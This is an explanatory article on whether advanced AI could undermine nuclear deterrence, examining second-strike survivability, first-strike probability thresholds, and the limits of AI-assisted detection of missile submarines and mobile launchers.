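# Whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

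## What does nuclear deterrence rest on?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the threatening state could still carry it out even after the worst attack its enemy could launch. Deterrence therefore rests on weapons that survive, people who can still order their use, and missiles or aircraft that can get past defenses to their targets. Analysts disagree about whether advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, could eliminate one of these.

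Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think a country with a large lead in AI would still have to restrain its behaviour towards nuclear-armed rivals as long as those rivals could retaliate. If AI removed their ability to retaliate, the leading country could threaten and coerce in a way no rival could match.

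A state can deter an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by threatening consequences that would outweigh the gains, which they call deterrence by punishment. Nuclear deterrence relies almost entirely on the threat of punishment, because no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

### The second strike

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, when many people thought the problem was to have more or better bombers and rockets than the Soviet Union. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb might destroy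 a great many modern jets and missiles, so a force that looked formidable could be worth very little right after an attack. Counting warheads is therefore mostly the wrong way to compare two nuclear powers.

Nuclear deterrence rests on having weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. A handful of missiles could destroy a thousand warheads kept at three airfields. Forty warheads on a submarine somewhere in the Atlantic would survive the same attack, so they deter better than the thousand.

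When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even if the other fires first. This is called mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s.

Vulnerable weapons also make a crisis more dangerous. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an older argument that Moscow would be tempted to attack if a Russian first strike could destroy most US forces. Moscow would also feel pressure to attack, because it would suspect that the Americans, knowing how exposed they were, meant to fire first. Neither side has this reason to hurry if both trust their ability to retaliate after a first strike. Strategic stability is analysts' term for a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to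 race for more arms.

### Where the weapons are

States keep their weapons alive by hardening them, hiding them or moving them, and each kind of launcher depends on a different mix.

A silo is a reinforced underground tube that holds one missile. Rivals know where the silos are, so they rely on strength and numbers to survive, since an attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each silo. A state can also fire its silo missiles before the incoming warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Russia and China drive theirs between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting. The United States has no mobile launchers, which Winter-Levy attributes to how Americans would feel about nuclear missiles on their highways.

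An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. It can stay submerged for months in water that radar cannot penetrate, and analysts generally regard it as the most survivable launcher. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false, but they are easy to destroy on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's parked bombers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that Russia had about 67 strategic bombers before 2025 and about 60 in January 2026.

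Their estimates for all nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026 look like this:

| State | Usable warheads | Land-based missile launchers | SSBNs | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 intercontinental, in silos and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 intercontinental, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
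| China | 620 | 775 of various ranges, in silos and mobile | 6 | 20 |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | none, but 5 diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | number uncertain | none | none listed |

These figures are less certain than they appear because several governments have become more secretive and New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

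How warheads are spread across launchers matters more here than the totals. The United States has about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads on submarines. Russia has about half of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles. Britain relies entirely on submarines, normally with one on patrol carrying about 40 warheads. China assigns about 509 of its 620 warheads to land-based missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it stores most of them apart from the missiles in peacetime, with perhaps 34 on operational forces. China's ability to retaliate therefore depends partly on having time to put warheads on missiles.

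No single breakthrough would affect all nuclear-armed states equally. A reliable way to find submarines would put Britain's whole deterrent at risk but leave Pakistan's untouched. Reliable tracking of missile trucks would be a serious concern for Russia and China but not for Britain.

### Three ways to stop retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a state could stop a rival from retaliating. It could destroy the rival's weapons in a disarming first strike (called a "splendid" first strike in older literature), which would require locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as every silo. It could block the order to retaliate by disabling the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), through which leaders learn of an attack and direct their forces. Or it could let the rival fire and shoot down the incoming weapons. Attacks on nuclear weapons or their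 command systems, rather than on cities, are called counterforce.

An attacker could combine these methods. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command systems might be most useful for delaying the victim's response, which would give the attacker longer to hunt for submarines and trucks. Missile defence could help against any missiles the victim still managed to launch. Lalwani thinks American interceptors would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile but would do far worse against a barrage, and a successful first strike would at least leave fewer missiles to intercept.

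But a combined attack has more parts that can go wrong, and it has to do its damage almost all at once, before the victim can use its remaining forces. The attacker cannot rehearse this against the real target. Probing an adversary's command networks to test malware could look like the start of the attack.

### How sure an attacker has to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attempt a disarming first strike. Success would bring a gain *V*. Failure, meaning that the victim retaliates, would bring a loss *D*. The government puts the probability of success at *p*, and doing nothing counts as zero. The attack is worth making only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

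*pV* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

The attacker needs to be 91% sure if the loss is ten times the gain, and 99% sure if it is a hundred times the gain. Nobody can measure the true ratio, but a hundred does not seem unreasonable when *D* is the destruction of the attacker's own major cities and *V* is more freedom to act in world politics.

An attacker would find it very hard to be 99% sure of a successful first strike, because it would have to destroy every weapon. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, which would be a huge advance in anti-submarine warfare. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need roughly a 99.9% chance against each. Destroying every truck-mounted missile is harder still,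 since there are more of them. Kristensen and Korda count about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles in China, and an attacker with a 99% chance against each would destroy them all only about 27% of the time.

Missing even one submarine would be catastrophic. Winter-Levy says one could carry as many as 200 warheads, but according to Kristensen and Korda, an American ballistic missile submarine has 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, which makes 80 to 100.

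This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each boat's survival is independent of the others', which is probably false. If the attacker relies on one new method of detection, that method may work against every boat or fail against every boat. In the extreme case, where all ten survive or sink together, the chance of total success rises from 60% to 95%. That is still short of 99%, and a failed attack would now leave ten submarines afloat instead of one. Small fleets are another exception, because the attacker has fewer boats to sink. Britain has only one on patrol.

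A leader's trust in a system can also differ from how good the system is. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To believe this, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, including the ones nobody had thought of. A president who thought there was a 5% chance that it had missed something would be only 95% confident, whatever the system's own estimate.

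The formula's weak spot is its assumption that a government loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to strike anyway, with the same loss *D*. Waiting is then worth −*qD*, and the threshold falls to (1 − *q*)*D* / (*V* + *D*). If *D* is a hundred times *V* and the government sees a 30% chance of attack, it needs to be only about 69% sure that its own strike will succeed. Making nuclear war more terrible barely helps, because the threshold stays near 1 − *q* once *D* is large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a related result in a model of the race to build human-level AI, where the size of a catastrophe does not restrain the players if all of them suffer it whoever causes it. That model does not cover nuclear attack, so the parallel is limited. The 99% threshold applies when the government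 does not fear an imminent attack. In a crisis the threshold can fall much lower, and the best protection against that is for both sides to have forces that can survive a first strike.

Leaders may hold back from a nuclear attack for reasons other than fear of nuclear retaliation. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' doubts that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

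### Does it matter how many warheads survive?

So far *D* has been a single number, as if one surviving warhead did the same harm as three hundred. Strategists have argued for decades about whether this is reasonable, and the answer largely determines how much an imperfect AI advantage would matter.

On the assured destruction view, which Winter-Levy describes as the dominant one among academics, deterrence holds as long as enough warheads would survive a first strike to retaliate with devastating force. If an attacker destroyed 90% of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, and no government would consider the outcome a victory. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes "optimists" who go further. They hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, since even a small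 chance of retaliation weighs heavily on an attacker. People who think this way consider hunting for the other side's weapons pointless, and also dangerous because it frightens the other side.

The rival view is that states should pursue damage limitation, which means reducing, but not eliminating, the harm an opponent's nuclear forces could do. Its supporters say there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and that a state which can limit the damage makes more believable threats and so may deter better. Damage limitation has long been US government policy. Its academic defenders include Lieber and Press (2017), who argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

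Critics reply that this drives an arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024) answers that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. That answer is weaker than it sounds, because they could have been reacting to forces the United States already had. Lieber and Press themselves once wrote that the United States "could conceivably disarm" the long-range arsenals of Russia or China (quoted by ISSF, a forum for reviews of security scholarship), and people in Moscow and Beijing presumably read that too.

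On a strict assured destruction view, the attacker loses the full 100*V* if any of the ten submarines survives. There is a 40% chance that at least one does, so the expected loss is about 40*V*. If the attacker instead loses only 10*V* for each surviving boat, the expected loss is 5*V*, because half a boat survives on average. Attacking when no war is expected would be a terrible idea in either case. But a government that believed war was coming anyway, with all ten boats about to fire, would compare 5*V* with 100*V*, and it might find the attack very attractive.

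The two camps are partly answering different questions. Assured destruction seems the better guide to what a leader would do in ordinary times. Damage limitation explains why governments keep paying for counterforce, and why an AI system that could find nine tenths of an adversary's weapons instead of half could matter in a crisis, even if it never made a disarming strike safe. Better sensors will not determine how much damage is unacceptable, which is, as Winter-Levy says, a political question.

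### What deterrence does not prevent

A secure second strike discourages a deliberate, all-out attack by a government that wants to survive, but it does not deter many other kinds of violence. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) generalize from this case that proxy wars between nuclear powers stay conventional, and that the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to advanced AI with its nuclear arsenal intact, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe.

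The more confident two rivals are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer it looks to fight a small war. Cold War theorists called this the stability-instability paradox, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* counts it among the old ideas that remain useful for thinking about AI.

Coercion also continues under nuclear deterrence, but within limits. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear powers as depending on a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more about the outcome can run a higher risk of escalation. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success in making it do things it strongly objects to, though pressure sometimes works on lesser matters.

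Nuclear war could also start by accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* points out that a false alarm starts a war only if somebody decides to act on it, so the remedy is to constrain that decision as well as to prevent the alarm. A leader who knows that enough weapons will survive an attack can wait to see whether the alarm is real. One who doubts it may give launch authority to more junior commanders in case an attack cuts off the capital, which increases the number of people who could mistakenly act on a false alarm.

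## Could AI find submarines hidden at sea?

The weapons most likely to survive a first strike are on submarines, so anyone who claims that AI could end nuclear deterrence has to explain how it would find those submarines. Navies might use AI to detect more with the sensors they already have, mainly by picking a submarine's sound out of the noise of the sea. A country might also use AI to speed up the research and manufacturing of new sensors, then build them in numbers that nobody can afford today. The first approach would probably help a little, but analysts disagree much more about the second.

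### Why submarines are hard to find

An SSBN is close to 170 metres long, and the American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of whether Chinese, Russian and American SSBNs will stay survivable. Seawater absorbs radar almost at the surface, and laser light reaches a few hundred metres down at best. Sound travels much further, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening.

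Submarine builders have responded by isolating the machinery from the hull and designing quieter propellers. On patrol, captains move slowly and stay deep. The sea is also full of noise from ships and natural sources. In 2009 two nuclear-missile submarines, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident as a sign of how hard it has become for submarines to detect each other.

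### From hearing a submarine to sinking it

Detecting a submarine means noticing that one is nearby. Localising it means working out its position precisely enough to aim at it, and tracking it means keeping that position up to date as it moves. An attacker planning a disarming strike has to do all of this for every submarine at once, and then destroy them all at the same time.

A submarine's last known position quickly loses its value for targeting. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern SSBN within 2.25 miles (about 3.6 km). After an hour, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 9 km of its last known position, and covering that circle would take at least seven such charges. After three hours, it would take about sixty.

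False alarms make submarines harder to detect and to track. A detection system that ignores faint signals will miss submarines, but most faint signals are noise. Searching a large area means judging thousands or millions of signals every hour. At a million an hour, one false alarm per thousand signals would add up to a thousand an hour. Tracking software then has to work out which contacts belong together, and Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power. AI therefore can't always make up for poor data with more computing.

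The search itself is partly luck, since a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunter has already checked. If one complete sweep of an area takes time *T*, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine by time *t* is roughly

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

That gives 63% after one sweep's worth of searching and 95% after three. It never reaches 100%.

Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, would take to find five SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters. His assumptions favour the hunters, who know which fifth of the area each SSBN is in, detect everything within 10 km, get no false alarms and face no interference. Even so, one complete sweep takes 63 days. The chance of finding all five SSBNs is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180. American patrol areas are about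 ten times larger, so a similar search for American SSBNs would take about ten times as long.

### What AI adds to listening

Passive sonar means listening through underwater microphones without sending out any sound. The passive sonar equation describes when it works:

*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*

All the terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 means ten times the power. The signal excess, *SE*, is how far the submarine's sound exceeds the minimum for detection, so a positive value means that detection is likely. *SL*, the source level, is how loud the submarine is. *TL*, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the microphones. *NL* is the level of background noise. *AG*, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many microphones so that they favour sound from one direction. *DT*, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise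 ratio required for the system to report a contact. AI can improve the array gain and detection threshold, but it can't increase the source level or reduce the background noise.

If sound spreads out equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the transmission loss at range *r* is 20 log₁₀ *r*. If better signal processing then lowers the detection threshold by 6 decibels, the system can tolerate 6 decibels more loss, which doubles the detection range because 20 log₁₀ 2 is about 6. A fixed sensor would then cover four times the area, while a moving searcher would sweep a strip twice as wide and so search an area only twice as fast.

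Doubling the detection range in Stefanick's campaign would raise the chance of finding all five ballistic missile submarines within 60 days from about 10% to about 45%. That is a big improvement from a change in software, but the 6-decibel gain assumed here is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not a measurement of what AI can do.

But making a submarine 6 decibels quieter cancels the whole gain. Rising background noise can have the same effect. Shipping has been raising the noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, by about 10 decibels a decade, which would cancel the gain in six years. *Climate Change and Military Power (2024)* adds that ocean warming is changing how sound travels underwater.

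Local conditions matter even more. Researchers who measured how sound carries over the edge of the continental shelf east of the Chinese island of Hainan found that a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. If sound spreads spherically, a difference of 20 decibels changes the range tenfold. Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. By their estimates, an array of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km, while a long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km.

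In the most recent study of these technologies, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), Eli Sanchez examined the technologies in the debate over whether the oceans will become transparent, including quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals could improve detection, and he describes its advances as evolutionary, not revolutionary. He thinks a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

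Stefanick reaches a similar view of AI from the engineering literature. Neural networks seem to detect submarines best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. With enough training data, they can beat conventional classifiers, but their performance still drops when the signal is weak relative to the noise. Nobody has comprehensively tested how well they work as sea conditions change. A navy also has far more recordings of its own submarines than of a rival's newest ones, which probably limits what it can train a network to recognise.

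### How the United States lost track of Soviet submarines

The US Navy tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines well in the late 1960s and 1970s, without modern AI. The submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to come close to the United States, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get there. The Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. Sound can travel hundreds of miles through a deep layer of the ocean, so the microphones could detect a distant submarine and give its rough position. Aircraft and attack submarines then located it more precisely.

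American attack submarines were so much quieter than Soviet SSBNs that they could follow one unnoticed for long periods. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

*The Third Battle* (2000), a history by Owen Cote of MIT of the contest between the US Navy and Soviet submarines, dates the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare to 1960–1980 and calls the following decade "Acoustic Parity". Soviet submarines had become quieter, and their missiles' longer range let them stay in bastions, areas of sea near the Soviet coast that the Soviet navy could defend. Much of that water was too shallow for sound to travel as it does in the deep ocean. The Americans still found many of the submarines with towed microphones and by tapping Soviet undersea cables, as Pimpale recounts, so the American advantage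 faded gradually.

The United States can probably no longer rely on finding an enemy's ballistic missile submarines. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that China's were quiet enough that the navy couldn't count on finding them once a crisis had begun. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

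Fanell wanted the navy to follow every Chinese SSBN from the moment it left port, to avoid having to search for it later. Stefanick agrees that this is the most plausible way to threaten SSBNs during a long war, but it would occupy a large part of the attack fleet in peacetime and expose it to Chinese sensors near the ports.

### Active sonar, magnetism and neutrinos

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. Pimpale estimates that low-frequency active sonar has a range of roughly 50 to 100 km, though the exact figures aren't public. Because the sound has to travel out and back, a 6-decibel gain in processing extends the range by only about 40%. A submarine can also hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it can leave before it is detected.

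A navy using active sonar can separate the loud transmitter from silent receivers, so that a submarine won't know where the receivers are. AI could help sort the echoes. Stefanick expects such networks to be among the most cost-effective sensors of the next 20 years, but mostly for countries guarding their own waters, where they can maintain the equipment and don't mind making noise.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft can detect this distortion at about a kilometre, and some people claim new quantum sensors could detect it at 6 km. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so six times the range requires 216 times the sensitivity. AI might help separate the hull's signal from natural variation in the field, although a decoy with a similar magnetic signature could fool a very sensitive detector.

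If the claimed 6-km detection range held up at sea, an aircraft flying at 500 km an hour and detecting submarines to either side could sweep 30 million square kilometres in 5,000 flying hours. About 200 drones could do that in a little over a day. But Sanchez concluded that quantum sensors don't offer a real improvement in detection, and the drones would be easy to see.

Pimpale is also somewhat optimistic about detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit. No shielding can stop these particles, but they pass through detectors just as easily. He points to a recent experiment that detected neutrinos from a reactor using only a 3 kg target, and to a theoretical 10,000-fold improvement over current detectors. But a detector 10 km from a reactor receives only a millionth of the neutrinos it would receive at 10 metres, which would more than cancel that improvement. His more hopeful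 case relies on a quantum effect that would allow vastly smaller detectors, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a detector is physically possible.

### Radar and lasers from orbit

Pimpale is most interested in satellites because they could search the whole ocean without any idea where a submarine is. He proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to help locate and follow the submarines.

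A moving submarine leaves a wake of turbulence and waves that can spread to the surface, where synthetic aperture radar might detect them. This radar combines many radar returns into a detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. Commercial satellites already offer a resolution of 25 cm, but finer resolution doesn't help much if the disturbance at the surface is too faint to tell apart from ordinary waves. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick describes, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and SSBNs on patrol are usually both slow and deep.

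Pimpale accepts that radar works best against shallow submarines, and therefore sees it as more of a threat to Russia and China than to the United States. He also suggests that the United States could covertly use Starlink communications satellites as radar receivers. This would still require a powerful radar pulse aimed at the sea, which the other side could detect.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale says it can detect submarines down to 200 metres and that China is developing a version that would reach 500 metres. Reaching 500 metres would be far harder. If clear ocean water removes 3% of the laser light per metre, only about five millionths of the light remains after travelling 200 metres down and back. At 500 metres, the returning light would be nearly 90 million times weaker still. Better software can pick out a faint signal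 from noise, but it can't do much when almost no light returns.

Coverage is a problem even at 200 metres. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need about 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. At a joule per pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser. Even if each pass cleared a strip 100 metres wide, which is a generous assumption, one beam moving at 7 km a second would cover only about 2,500 square kilometres an hour. Searching 30 million square kilometres once an hour would require about 12,000 beams over the patrol area at the same time, and many more in orbit, because satellites spend much of their time over land and other seas. Mass production driven by AI might conceivably supply that many, but nobody could hide a constellation of that size.

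Lidar also can't penetrate cloud. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for a clear day. That might work against submarines bunched together in one sea, but American submarines are spread over two oceans, and he says eight or nine are usually on patrol. If each of eight had an even chance of clear sky overhead, independently of the others, all eight would be under clear sky on about one day in 256. They would also need to be shallow enough for lidar to detect. Neither radar nor lidar works through sea ice, which covers part of the area where Russian submarines operate.

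### Following them with drones

An attacker that can find submarines one at a time and follow each one doesn't have to catch them all in the open on the same day. This is the best argument for drones, and AI would directly help them follow submarines. A drone trailing a submarine has to avoid obstacles and decide when to change course using only the direction of a faint sound, work that used to require an experienced crew. Pimpale expects autonomy to improve more than any other part of the problem, and that seems right.

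Better software wouldn't give the drone more fuel. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large underwater drone with an improved power system, which could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour before it ran out of power after about 12 days. An SSBN can stay out for months. Diesel engines would extend the drone's range but make a lot of noise. Pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors, but Stefanick replies that a reactor-powered drone would need all the quieting of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much as one.

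Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick calculates that if they can signal each other over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. Far fewer would be needed if a drone could report to a satellite, because its replacement could then come from much further away. With drones stationed 200 km apart, 250 would cover the same area. But the drone would have to come up or release a buoy to send its report, which might reveal it or make it lose the submarine. However cheap drones become, each would also have to hear one of the quietest submarines in the world through a small set of microphones mounted close to its own motor.

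### Decoys, bastions and the defender's AI

The country that owns the submarines can use most of the same technology, often more easily. Cote, quoted in Defense One (2020), believes that only the United States has the global presence and the full range of anti-submarine forces needed to threaten very quiet submarines. American submarines can reach the open ocean relatively undisturbed, while Russian and Chinese ones leave from ports close to American allies. So an American lead in AI would threaten Russia and China more than a Chinese lead would threaten the United States.

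Russia and China compensate by keeping their SSBNs in bastions, where intruding attack submarines face mines, aircraft and seabed sensors. In 2017 China announced plans to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. If an SSBN's crew suspect they are being followed, they can also lead the pursuer past friendly sensors, a practice Cold War analysts called delousing.

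The longer an intruder hunts for SSBNs in a bastion, the more likely the defender is to find it. If the defender's sensors find intruders at an average rate *a*, and the intruder finds SSBNs at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defender finds the intruder first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two rates start out equal and the defender triples its number of sensors, it should find the intruder first three times out of four.

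Deceiving an enemy's sensors is also inexpensive. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater speaker. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised the Surrogat, a drone with a range of about 1,400 km that imitates a submarine and lays false trails, although nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. In shallow water, sound loses many of its distinguishing features over distance, which makes a fake harder to spot. Defenders can also drown out sonar with noise or create false targets for radar satellites.

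AI should help defenders make better fakes, but Stefanick expects only a modest improvement because simple recordings already work well. He thinks AI will do more for fixed sensors in a country's own waters, where the navy can continuously collect background data and check the data against what it knows is there.

### Would a large lead in AI change the answer?

In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University forecast that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), written by one of the participants, explains that the group considered methods of both detection and evasion over a 30-year period. Such a forecast can allow for sensors not yet invented, which a review of known technologies can't rule out. But it gives a government very little to act on, because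 it doesn't identify a sensor that an attacker could trust.

Stefanick expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their technology more or less together. Pimpale instead imagines one country in the 2030s with a large lead in AI. He estimates that it could build the necessary surveillance system in two to four years, faster than its rival could redesign its submarines. He doesn't think any single sensor would be enough, so the system would use AI to combine data from many weak ones.

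Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. Two independent sensors that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time will both do so only 0.01% of the time. But a submarine that slows down and goes deeper makes less sound, leaves a fainter wake and gets further from the lasers, so several sensors are likely to miss it together. Captains can already do this with existing submarines and no AI. A large lead in AI might well expose shallow, noisy submarines in a bastion for a while, but Pimpale's timetable seems much too confident for American submarines in the deep ocean.

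He also argues that an attacker could tolerate missing a submarine or two. It might destroy a missed submarine from orbit within minutes of its first launch, when only one or two missiles had got away, and then try to intercept those. But at the American average of four or five warheads per missile, two missiles would carry eight to ten warheads, and the attacker would have to intercept all of them to avoid losing a city.

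## Could AI find mobile launchers and help destroy land-based missiles?

AI could do much more against mobile launchers than against silos, because mobile launchers survive by hiding, while rivals already know where the silos are. A missile in a silo survives only if the attacker's warheads miss, fail or arrive too late.

### What the hunter has to do

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to pick it out from ordinary lorries and decoys, find it again whenever the sensors lose sight of it, and land a warhead close enough before the launcher drives away.

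In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on their 2017 article, Lieber and Press argue that the same hunt would go better today because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved and computers get the data to commanders faster. They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

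Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, is more confident, and AI is central to his argument. He expects a breakthrough from combining drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informants, rather than from any one sensor, with AI directing the search and extracting the target from the data. Some of these sources would get around the usual ways of hiding a truck, since a camouflage net doesn't prevent the driver's phone from being tracked. But an army can take its drivers' phones away, and there are probably few security cameras in the forests where a launcher would hide.

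### How far a truck can get

If a second satellite passes 20 minutes after the first one sees a launcher, a launcher travelling at 60 km an hour could have moved up to 20 km. The area to search is at most a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres (π × 20²), and it is smaller in practice because no missile truck can drive at full speed across open country in every direction. If there is only one road, the launcher is somewhere on a 40 km stretch of it.

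If a warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km (a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic), it would take at least 45 warheads to cover the whole circle and about seven to cover the road. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) similarly estimates up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. At a dozen each, attacking China's 132 or so launchers for intercontinental missiles would take almost 1,600 warheads, nearly as many as the United States has deployed.

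More frequent satellite passes would reduce the area an attacker has to cover, but the launcher can keep driving during the 20 to 40 minutes that an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile takes to arrive. The area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. After five minutes it is only about 80 square kilometres, which three warheads could roughly cover. With a 30-minute flight, it grows to about 2,800 square kilometres even if satellites watched the truck until the missile was fired. If the last sighting was 20 minutes before firing, it grows to about 7,900. Compared with that 20-minute gap, perfect surveillance before launch would therefore shrink the area by less than two thirds.

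Mobility protects a launcher only if the crew moves it. A launcher that sits still for hours is about as easy to hit as a building once someone has found it, so crews have to move often or get enough warning to leave.

An attacker could account for a launcher's movement during the missile's flight by sending the missile new coordinates. Fetter and Sankaran say that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the updates or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also can't steer after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course for much longer, and Bracken expects AI to link surveillance to weapons like these. That would remove much of the launcher's advantage, but the attacker would have to build a new long-range force.

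### Watching from orbit

Cameras in orbit need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both about 30% of the time. In a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found only 64 hours when a satellite could have seen all four at once. In 2024 the American company Planet's 21 SkySat imaging satellites visited a given target about six times a day. Planet planned to raise that to 30, which would still leave 48 minutes between visits if they were evenly spaced.

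Radar works at night and through cloud, but following a launcher that stops and starts requires switching between two radar modes, and searchers can lose the launcher at each switch. Synthetic aperture radar can image a parked truck, though it covers much less ground when producing its sharpest images. Ground moving target indication detects vehicles by the way their motion shifts the frequency of the echo, so it loses a truck that stops.

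In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Building it and running it for 20 years would have cost $66–95 billion. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

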